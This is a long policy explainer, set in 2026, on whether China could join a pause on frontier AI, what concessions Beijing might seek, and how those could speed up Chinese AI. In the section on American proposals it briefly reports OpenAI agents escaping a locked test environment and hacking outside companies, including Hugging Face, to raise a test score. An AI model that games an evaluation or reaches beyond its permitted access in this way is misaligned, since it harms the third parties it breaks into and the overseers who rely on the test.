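# Bringing China into a pause on frontier AI: what Beijing might ask for, and what the concessions could do

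## What is a frontier pause, and why does it depend on China?

A frontier pause is an agreed halt to developing AI models more capable than those that exist. People could keep using today's models. In 2026 the idea spread from campaigners to executives and chief scientists at the companies that would have to pause, and the best-known version required China to stop too. Beijing may want something in return, and some of what it might want, such as advanced chips, could speed up the work that a pause is meant to hold back.

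### The basic terms

A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Pacing is milder than a pause. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research group Forethought, defines pacing as deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the computing power that labs spend on it, while continuing to deploy AI. Press reports sometimes confuse the two by calling both a pause, but many supporters of pacing reject a pause.

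Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised AI chips, that labs use to train and run models. Export controls are government limits on foreign sales of those chips, the equipment that makes them, or related technology. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes American controls on China that cover chips above certain performance thresholds, restrict chipmaking tools, and blacklist Chinese companies through the Entity List. The controls also change with politics. In January 2026, President Trump was easing the ban so that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. In an interview quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

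Besides acquiring more chips, developers can strengthen a model through distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger model to copy its abilities. Distillation requires many of the stronger model's answers but no access to its inner workings, so a chip ban does little to stop it directly. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are even easier to build on.

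A concession is something the United States or its allies would give Beijing in return for joining a deal. Verification is how each party checks that the other is keeping the deal. Verifying a deal on AI is hard, partly because a data centre can train a forbidden model on the same chips that run a permitted one.

### The American proposals of 2026

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to openly ask for a mechanism that would let the whole world pause together, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. It was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, perhaps faster than people can follow. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment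 and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the model-hosting firm Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test.

A week later, employees of the frontier labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatories when Mowshowitz reprinted it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked Washington to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask anyone to use those tools yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don’t want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

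The signers wrote that they had turned to a government because each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. By a rough count that Mowshowitz reproduces, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

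1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

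Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". It was meant to gain time, "even an extra year or two", before models reach critical levels of capability, and to use that time for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. So the plan combines negotiating with China and holding it back. Anthropic had already given a reason for doing both in a set of scenarios for 2028. It expects safety talks with China to go best if America has defended its advantage in computing power.

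The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), turned the plan into an outline for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, tests and audits of models, outside evaluators working inside the labs, a speed limit meant to keep labs short of full recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He again wanted to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he endorsed three bills to tighten those controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

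On 6 December, Amodei backed a pause after all, writing on X that if there were a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China, then yes, we should do it". The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) quotes the post. He rated the chances of such a pause as "very low", and the chances of sustaining it for long as lower still, "but we should try". He thought another kind of slowdown more realistic, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China* (2026). In that scenario, democracies would adopt controls, including export measures that constrain China, and China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party.

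This is only a partial reversal. One of his November reasons against pausing was that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and a verified pause that binds China addresses that concern. His other reasons, that the benefits are great and that safe AI is possible, still apply to a global pause as much as to an American one. President Trump has rejected calls for a pause, arguing that restrictions would give China an edge, The News International reports.

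Amodei also has money at stake. Anthropic went public on 19 November, between the September essay and its sequel. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that his concern is genuine but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, for instance by obliging competitors to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai makes a similar complaint about one of his earlier policy essays. Chinese open models compete with Anthropic's products, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in the Global Times, so tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would weaken Anthropic's commercial rivals as well as a geopolitical rival of the United States. None of this refutes the argument for a pause, and a real pause would presumably hurt a company that has just persuaded investors it will grow. But a market leader would also choose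 a freeze that keeps the export controls in place, and Chinese negotiators will probably notice that.

### How big is the American lead?

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argues in his September essay that democracies can slow down only by the amount of the lead that American companies hold over Chinese projects, because China would pull ahead if they slowed by more.

One way to state the lead in model capability is in months, usually counted from when the best American model reaches a given score on some set of tests to when a Chinese model matches it. Parrack says only that the lead in research and development is a "few" months. Any such figure is imprecise, because it changes with the choice of tests and normally covers only released models, while American labs also keep stronger ones in-house. The lead can also shrink suddenly. Parrack calls it "functionally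 illusory" if China can distil American models, steal their parameters or copy the research behind them. Bauschard objects more fundamentally that one country can be ahead on a mathematics benchmark while the other is ahead in robots and factories.

The other way is to compare compute. Parrack estimates the ratio at about 9 to 1 in America's favour as of October 2026, and describes this as a lead of several years. The simplest measure is the total number of calculations that each side's chips can perform, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, used this measure and got about 10 to 1. The two figures are separate rough estimates, so the difference between them is not evidence of a decline. Smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries make any such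 count less certain.

America's lead in research speed is smaller than its 9 to 1 lead in compute, partly because that compute is spread over several competing labs. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Because researchers can only run so much of their work in parallel, he reckons the American lab's research is about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. That is close to a square-root rule (the square root of 3.5 is 1.87), under which quadrupling a lab's compute would double its research speed.

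Amodei wants an extra year or two, but America's lead in models is only a few months. On his premise, that lead alone cannot cover the delay, so most of it has to come from China slowing down too, whether by agreement or because export controls force it to. Parrack disputes the premise and argues that America's compute lead makes pacing feasible even without China.

### Two versions of the game

Axios called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma. That may be right, but another game looks almost the same and would require different policies. Suppose each government either stops or races, and ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Each cell shows the American ranking first and the Chinese second.

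**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

**Assurance game**

| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Washington does better by racing whether China stops (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). Beijing faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both stopped. In the assurance game, Washington still races if it expects China to race, but it prefers to stop if it is sure that China will stop (4 against 3). Stopping together is then stable, but racing together is stable too.

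The tables differ only in whether a government would rather win the race alone or have everyone stop, which depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is. Let *W* be the value of winning, *M* the value of a mutual pause, and *d* the chance that racing ends in a disaster that wipes out even the winner's gains. If a disaster is worth zero, racing alone is worth (1 − *d*)*W*, which beats the pause whenever *d* is below 1 − *M*/*W*. If winning is worth twice as much as a pause, a government prefers to race as long as it puts the risk of disaster below 50%. If winning is worth only a quarter more, the threshold is 20%.

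People who expect a huge prize therefore tend to see a prisoner's dilemma. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), predicts that superintelligence will bring "a decisive military advantage", which makes *W* enormous. A commenter on *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* counters that if AI leads to doom, it hardly matters which country built it. AI Impacts, a research group, is sceptical that the race traps anyone who sincerely believes in the danger. Several heads of frontier labs call the risk huge and imminent, so what stops them from agreeing on a mutual pause, and calling China's leader if necessary? They may lack assurance that others would pause too, or they may still prefer to win.

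The two governments may also be playing different games. Amodei's December post describes a player in an assurance game, who will stop if sure the other side will too. Trump's objection fits either game, because stopping alone is the worst outcome in both. Beijing has its own reason to rank a mutual pause lower, since it is behind and a freeze would keep it there.

In an assurance game, a pause depends mostly on verification. If we treat the rankings as amounts, Washington should stop once it thinks China is more than 50% likely to do the same. If being left behind is much worse, say −5 instead of 1, the required confidence rises to 87.5%. Inspectors would have to supply that confidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, certainty that the other side has stopped doesn't help by itself, because each side gets its best outcome by racing while the other has stopped. Verification then helps only if inspectors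 catch a cheat early and the other side resumes work or imposes a penalty, so that the cheat never gets the 4 for racing alone.

Concessions also work differently in the two games. In a prisoner's dilemma, Beijing needs a reward for pausing, and the reward has to end if Beijing stops complying. An extra 2 points that Beijing receives only while it keeps the pause raises the value of pausing from 3 to 5, above the 4 for cheating. If Beijing gets the 2 points in advance and keeps them whatever it does, both values rise by 2 and cheating is still worth more. Washington can restore a tariff, but it cannot easily recall a shipment of chips. In an assurance game, Beijing already prefers the mutual pause, so a concession is useful mainly as evidence that Washington intends to keep its side. Chips are risky evidence because they may add more to the value of secret racing, which starts at 3, than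 to the value of keeping the deal, which starts at 4. If the difference is large enough, racing becomes the better choice and the assurance game turns into a prisoner's dilemma.

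## Would Beijing agree to a pause?

Beijing has given no clear answer. Chinese officials have condemned American plans to slow AI down while keeping chips from China, and when a reporter asked in December about a global pause, the foreign ministry talked about the United Nations instead. The Chinese government has also become noticeably more worried about losing control of AI. But Washington has not publicly offered a pause, so nobody knows how Beijing would respond to a real offer.

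### What Chinese officials, scholars and labs have said

Beijing's harshest response came in September, straight after Amodei's first essay on pacing. Stan reports that Beijing called his plan a Cold War script. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times had dismissed the essay in an editorial the day before (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

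Besides calling for chip controls, Amodei's essay warned of "grave danger" if China took the lead. No Chinese official could have welcomed that, whatever they thought about slowing down. The replies are therefore good evidence that Beijing rejects a slowdown with export controls attached, but little evidence of its view of a mutual one. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia made a similar distinction, saying in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms.

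A better test came on 8 December, two days after Amodei backed a global pause, when a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry whether China would agree to one. Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026) gives the Chinese text of the answer, in which the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, did not use the word "pause". She said that the ministry had noted the remarks, that AI should benefit humanity, and that governments should judge carefully how far to regulate it and promptly improve their safeguards against loss of control. She added that China supported in-depth exchanges on AI safety at the United Nations and other multilateral forums, leading to a global framework with broad consensus.

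Spokespeople rarely announce new policy in reply to a businessman's post on X, so the evasion is weak evidence either way. The preference for the UN is more informative, because Guo had also expressed it in September, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). At the UN, China can negotiate alongside developing countries that want more access to AI, instead of facing the leader alone as it would in a two-sided deal. But a framework that needs broad consensus could take years to agree, while AI models improve in months.

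Chinese institutions write more freely about the danger when Amodei isn't the subject. In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. An essay in Qiushi isn't a government decision, but the Party uses the journal more to instruct its own officials than to address foreign readers. In September, China had published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework, which covers autonomous agents and recursive self-improvement. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia, told The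 Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government have "more common ground than people might assume".

Some Chinese scholars have gone further than their government. In March 2024, at a meeting in Beijing, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who chairs a national expert committee on AI governance, joined Western scientists in proposing red lines for AI. One would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval. That is narrower than a pause, but it would restrict the kind of research that worries Anthropic most.

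The labs' views are harder to judge. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that human-level AI was only a starting point and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Two months later Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, said at a state-backed conference that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society, and that technology companies should warn people about it. Neither asked for a slowdown, and China has had no equivalent of the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. Organising one would be risky for employees of a Chinese company, so their silence doesn't show that they disagree with the statement.

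### Three summits and an AI dialogue

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, first in Beijing in May. In August, former officials and experts from both countries held semi-official talks in Beijing, where the American side said the two countries needed to respond to AI risks (Jeong 2026, *시진핑 방미 앞두고 美中 '1.5트랙 대화'…무역·AI 협력 논의*).

China and the United States reached their agreements on AI in September, around Xi's state visit to Washington. According to China's Ministry of Commerce in *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*, Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set up an AI dialogue within the existing trade talks, held a first exchange on risks and benefits, and promised another by the end of November. The two countries also agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, which some people compared to the Cold War "red telephone".

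Because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, it involves Bessent and He Lifeng, who are senior enough to exchange AI commitments for economic ones, unlike the officials at the single round of AI talks in Geneva in 2024. But the dialogue could also suffer if trade relations worsen, and the current tariff truce lasts only until 10 January 2027.

The incident channel was vague from the start. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it. The governments also used different names for the subject. The White House said that both had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, and the Chinese one uses "AI" throughout. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are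 Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found that in mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Before the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said that it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

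The public evidence doesn't settle whether that session happened. The official Chinese account of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), doesn't mention any session of the dialogue. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control. Reuters' report of Bessent's interview the next day, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), doesn't mention a session either. He Lifeng attended the leaders' meeting and Bessent had also travelled to Shenzhen, so they may well have talked about AI there, but neither account describes a result, such as shared testing methods or rules for the incident channel.

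Bessent did announce that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human. This would extend a promise from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account contains only Xi's general remark about human control, and, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the military promise would work. Both sides also give up little by making it, since few generals want to let a machine run a war.

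After three summits, the US and Chinese governments have a dialogue, an alert channel without published rules, and a principle about military AI. They have not agreed to limit the development of any model. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Washington hasn't offered a pause

Bessent argues that the United States cannot pause because China will not. Trump's objection is more basic. In September he played down calls for a slowdown, saying that America was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He also called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax". At the September summit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week later he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects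 calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

Bessent returned to the theme after Shenzhen, saying that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. To Beijing, this must look much like the plan in Amodei's essay without the slowdown.

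Bessent's claim about China may be true, but nobody has tested it, because Washington hasn't offered a pause. China also has reasons not to propose one first. A country that is behind and asks for a halt looks desperate, and it invites the country ahead to demand concessions. Each government can therefore point to the other's silence as proof that a pause is impossible. If both are playing the assurance game, both could keep waiting even though they would prefer to stop.

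### Reasons to join and reasons to refuse

Beijing's best reason to join is that it doesn't want to lose control of AI either. The Communist Party treats any rival centre of power as a threat, so it has cause to fear software that acts on its own. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, has called for faster work on a system to manage AI risks. This gives some support to Amodei's hope that the Party will slow AI down for its own safety.

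However, that fear is a reason to control AI at home, which Beijing can do without a treaty. A treaty would bring foreign inspectors, or at least foreign monitoring equipment, near China's most sensitive computers. The more the Party thinks of AI as a matter of state security, the less it will want them there. Concern for regime security may therefore make China more likely to slow its own AI development without making it more likely to sign a treaty.

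Being behind also gives Beijing reasons both for and against a pause. A freeze would hold China in second place, and Su describes AI as a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing won't jeopardise after spending years narrowing the gap. But a freeze would also stop the Americans from pulling further ahead. Which matters more depends on how Beijing expects the gap to change. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab does research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one. If neither could learn from the other, the American lab would gain almost another year's worth of Chinese research each year. The actual lead is only a few months, presumably because Chinese labs learn a great deal from American models and publications. If Beijing expects them to keep learning this way, it should prefer to race. If it expects American labs to restrict access to their work, or to speed up by automating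 their research, second place today could look better than a distant second place in 2028.

A pause might also give China time to improve its chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200s they could buy under licence, as they tried to build their own chip industry. He thought that industry was probably many years behind. An agreement that stopped new models but left chip factories alone would let China work on its main weakness while halting progress in America's main strength. Beijing should find such an agreement attractive, and Washington should be wary of it for the same reason.

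Economic growth is a weaker reason for Beijing to refuse a pause than it first appears. China's latest Five-Year Plan puts AI at the centre of its development strategy, and local governments offer funding and cheaper rent to attract AI companies. But the plan is mostly about using AI, which a frontier pause would still allow. A separate government programme, "AI Plus", aims for more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and much of that could go ahead with today's models. The growth objection is probably also weaker for China than for American labs, whose investors are paying for the next model.

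That leaves distrust, which seems to be the largest obstacle. When the people proposing a pause also say they want democracies to stay as far ahead as possible, a Chinese official can reasonably suspect that the pause is another way to keep them ahead. Judging by its incentives, I think Beijing would almost certainly refuse a pause that left every American restriction in place, but might seriously consider one that eased some of them. Nobody outside the leadership can check this judgement about its motives, though.

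### Does China keep its arms-control promises?

China's history suggests that the first difficulty would be getting it to sign a deal, although many Americans expect it to sign and then cheat.

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere. China hadn't yet built a bomb, and it denounced the treaty as a fraud meant to protect the existing nuclear powers' monopoly. It tested its first bomb the next year. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty only in September 1996, two months after finishing its last series of tests. Today it refuses to join nuclear arms talks with Washington and Moscow, arguing that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut theirs first. China has roughly 600 warheads and the United States has about 3,700. Chinese diplomats could use the same argument about compute, where the ratio is even more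 lopsided.

China's record of keeping its promise not to test nuclear weapons is fairly good but disputed. It has announced no nuclear test since 1996, although neither it nor the United States has ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In February 2026 American officials accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020, which Beijing denied. The treaty organisation's sensors had detected two seismic events that day, but they were too small for it to determine the cause.

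Missile exports are the clearest case against China. In early 1992 Beijing promised to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that restrict missile exports, and Washington lifted some sanctions in return. American intelligence believed that by the end of that year Chinese companies were sending parts of the M-11 missile to Pakistan, and Washington imposed new sanctions in 1993. The Chinese government denied breaking its word and argued that the M-11's range fell within the guidelines. In Beijing's view, the United States had broken a deal first, when President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan in September 1992 despite a 1982 promise to reduce such sales.

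A 1997 bargain over Iran went better. China promised to start no new nuclear projects there and to wind down its existing ones. In exchange, President Clinton opened the way for American companies to sell nuclear technology to China. Beijing dropped a planned uranium conversion plant and by most accounts kept the promise, although Iran later built the plant itself from Chinese designs. This is the closest precedent for a concession that secured Chinese restraint. It also shows that knowledge already transferred can undermine a deal even when both signatories respect it.

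China has also declared former chemical weapons facilities and accepted hundreds of international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. American officials still say they can't certify that it fully complies, partly because of Chinese research that could have military uses.

The precedent most similar to AI is also the weakest. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking. The security firm FireEye found a sharp fall in Chinese intrusions, but the fall had begun in 2014, so the agreement can't have caused all of it. In late 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond what the deal allowed. Beijing denied this and accused Washington of hacking more.

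Chinese officials can point to American failures too. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. Leaving an agreement openly is different from cheating on it, but a partner that might leave after the next election is also a serious risk for a government deciding whether to stop developing a strategic technology for years.

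In these few cases, China did best when its promise was specific and outsiders could check compliance, so they don't support the claim that its signature is worthless. The hacking promise was hard to check, and a dispute over Taiwan disrupted the missile promise. A frontier pause would be harder to observe than a chemical plant, and disputes over Taiwan could disrupt it too. In July 2024, Beijing suspended nuclear arms talks with Washington over arms sales to the island.

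### Could Beijing make its own labs stop?

In principle, no large government is better placed than China's to order its companies to stop. Chinese companies have had to register certain algorithms with the state since 2022, and chatbot developers need official approval before a public launch. In November 2020 regulators halted Ant Group's stock-market debut, potentially the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. In September 2025 the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, according to the Financial Times. Su thinks this central authority might help China respond to an AI disaster faster than the United States could. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that either government is ready for a real loss of control over AI.

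However, people do evade Beijing's orders when they can make money by doing so. China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021. According to University of Cambridge data, the country's share of the world's mining power fell to zero that July, then recovered to about a fifth by September, apparently because miners were operating in secret. Those miners were hiding warehouses full of computers that used a lot of electricity, and a secret AI lab would have to do the same.

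China had agreed to stop producing CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer, but from about 2013 factories in its eastern provinces were evidently making it again. Foreign scientists noticed the rising emissions in 2018, and the next year a team led by Matthew Rigby at the University of Bristol traced much of the increase to Shandong and Hebei. Beijing cracked down and emissions fell. The central government could enforce the rule once it decided to, but the cheating had gone on for about five years before foreign measurements exposed it.

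Frontier AI should be easier to police than foam factories, since only a few Chinese companies have enough chips to compete. Local officials might still protect a lab that they had subsidised. A project that Beijing itself wanted to keep, perhaps in the military, would be harder to stop. The Party has the power to shut down Alibaba's research, but it could use the same power to move the researchers to a secret project, and Chinese courts and newspapers would be unlikely to expose it.

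## What might Beijing ask for in return?

Beijing has never said what it would want in return for joining a pause. In other negotiations it has repeatedly asked for looser American controls on chips, and it would almost certainly ask again. Some other demands are also on record, meaning that Chinese officials or advisers have raised them with Americans or in public. The rest are only expected, meaning that analysts discuss them or that they follow from China's position.

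### The 2024 Geneva talks

On 14 May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first government talks on AI. According to The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026), the Chinese delegates refused to discuss AI safety until America lifted its export controls on advanced chips. If Beijing wanted that much just to discuss safety, it would presumably want more in return for a pause.

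But the article attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the talks, and the named accounts are milder. McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Americans sent technical experts who outlined the biggest shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He led policy on AI and China at President Biden's National Security Council, but doesn't say he attended the talks. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) likewise describes Chinese foreign-policy experts who were keen to get the controls lifted. Neither account describes a refusal to talk about safety.

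Neither government's official account mentions a precondition. The White House (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the two sides had exchanged views on AI safety. In the Chinese foreign ministry's account, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, both sides gave their views on AI risks, and China took a "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure". RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, read that last phrase as a reference to export controls.

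A flat refusal is also hard to reconcile with the length of the meeting and the makeup of China's delegation. About nine officials from each side talked for seven hours, and The Japan Times (2024) reported that both stressed a shared wish to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war triggered by a computer. A foreign ministry official led the Chinese delegation, which also included people from the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator. But diplomats write official summaries partly to hide disagreements, and the Chinese delegates may have read out general positions on risk and then declined to go into detail.

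Ryan Hass, a former American official at the Brookings Institution, blames poor preparation. In *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the meeting "shambolic" and says that the two sides arrived with different expectations. The Americans had announced that they wanted to exchange views on technical risks and sought no particular "deliverables" (Han, 2024, *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'*). They had also said that their technology controls were not up for negotiation, but the Chinese raised them anyway.

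China clearly used the Geneva talks to attack the chip controls. It may also have refused to discuss safety until the controls were lifted, but the evidence for that comes from anonymous sources and fits poorly with what both governments published.

### Requests since Geneva

In 2025 Chinese officials told experts in Washington that they wanted easier access to high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that feed data to an AI processor. Vice Premier He Lifeng's team also raised the issue in some of that year's trade talks with Bessent, according to a Financial Times report relayed in UNN's *China wants the US to ease export controls on chips*. They wanted this access as part of a trade deal, and the reports don't mention any promise about AI safety in return.

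Mark Beall, a former head of AI strategy at the Pentagon who now runs the AI Policy Network, heard a longer list in Beijing around the time of the May 2026 summit. He met Communist Party advisers, directors of AI labs and security strategists. He writes in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, published in Townhall, that their complaints always came in the same order: export controls, limits on remote access to compute, and additions to the Entity List. Then they asked to shift the conversation from competition to managed risk. First-hand accounts like this are rare, but Beall's hosts were not negotiating on China's behalf. He also wants tighter export controls, so he had reason to hear their complaints as proof that the controls work.

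By September, looser chip controls were one of Xi's top requests for his visit to Washington, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

The Economist article also reports that Chinese diplomats have floated "pausing" AI development, but gives no terms. The foreign ministry likewise named no concession when asked about a global pause in December.

### Chips, memory and chipmaking equipment

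AI chips are the most obvious concession, because they would give Chinese labs more compute as soon as they were installed. The Commerce Department, which the president can direct, licenses the exports. Hashim (2025), in *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again*, describes how quickly policy can change. The Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then licensed them in August 2025 in exchange for 15% of the revenue. By May 2026 it was allowing limited sales of the stronger H200 but not of more advanced designs such as the B30A, according to Domino Theory. Congress could make such deals harder by passing legislation such as the AI Overwatch bill, which would let its committees review and block chip sales much as they review arms sales.

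Washington can stop future chip shipments, but chips already in Chinese data centres will run for years. It could limit the damage by selling chips in small batches.

It isn't clear how much the Chinese government wants finished American chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips", not money. Yet the licensed H200s were still not moving to China in September 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*), and Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few. The labs want compute now, while the state also wants a chip industry that Washington can't cut off.

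High-bandwidth memory would help with the second aim, which may be why Chinese officials asked for it specifically. McGuire estimates that in 2026 China will produce about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms, and a shortage of this memory is one of the constraints. A critic quoted in Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) called looser memory controls "a gift to Huawei and SMIC", China's leading designer of AI chips and its largest contract chipmaker. The Commerce Department controls these exports too, although most of the memory comes from South Korea. Washington could cut off supplies again, but Chinese companies would keep whatever they had stockpiled.

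It is reasonable to expect Beijing to ask for chipmaking equipment, since American controls cover it and Beijing objects to the controls as a whole. This concession would probably do the most for China's independence in the long run. It is also the hardest hardware concession to reverse, because a machine can produce chips for many years and engineers learn from using it. Suppliers could withhold spare parts and servicing, which would hurt production but might not stop it. Washington couldn't grant this concession alone, because the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, come from the Dutch company ASML and need a Dutch export licence.

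### Cloud access and blacklists

Cloud access, which appears on Beall's list, would let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. In September Washington was still considering limits on such access, according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026), but the Commerce Department's November rules covered it. Undoing a weeks-old rule could be a fairly easy concession, although some members of Congress want to write the limits into law.

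Washington could also withdraw cloud access faster than any other concession that adds compute, because the chips never enter China and a data-centre operator can close an account in a day. The customer would still keep any model it had already trained and downloaded.

The third complaint Beall heard was about the Entity List. Removal from it would let a Chinese company buy American technology with fewer licences and make foreign partners less nervous about dealing with the company. A committee from several departments, including Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, manages the list and must vote unanimously to remove a company. Washington has bargained with the list before. In November 2023 it removed a Chinese police forensics institute to restart cooperation against fentanyl. As part of the 2025 trade truce, it suspended for a year a rule that extended the list to companies at least half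 owned by listed ones.

The committee can put a company back on the list by majority vote, but the company keeps what it bought while it was off the list. Removal would also do little for an AI lab if separate rules still barred it from buying the best chips.

### American models and safety research

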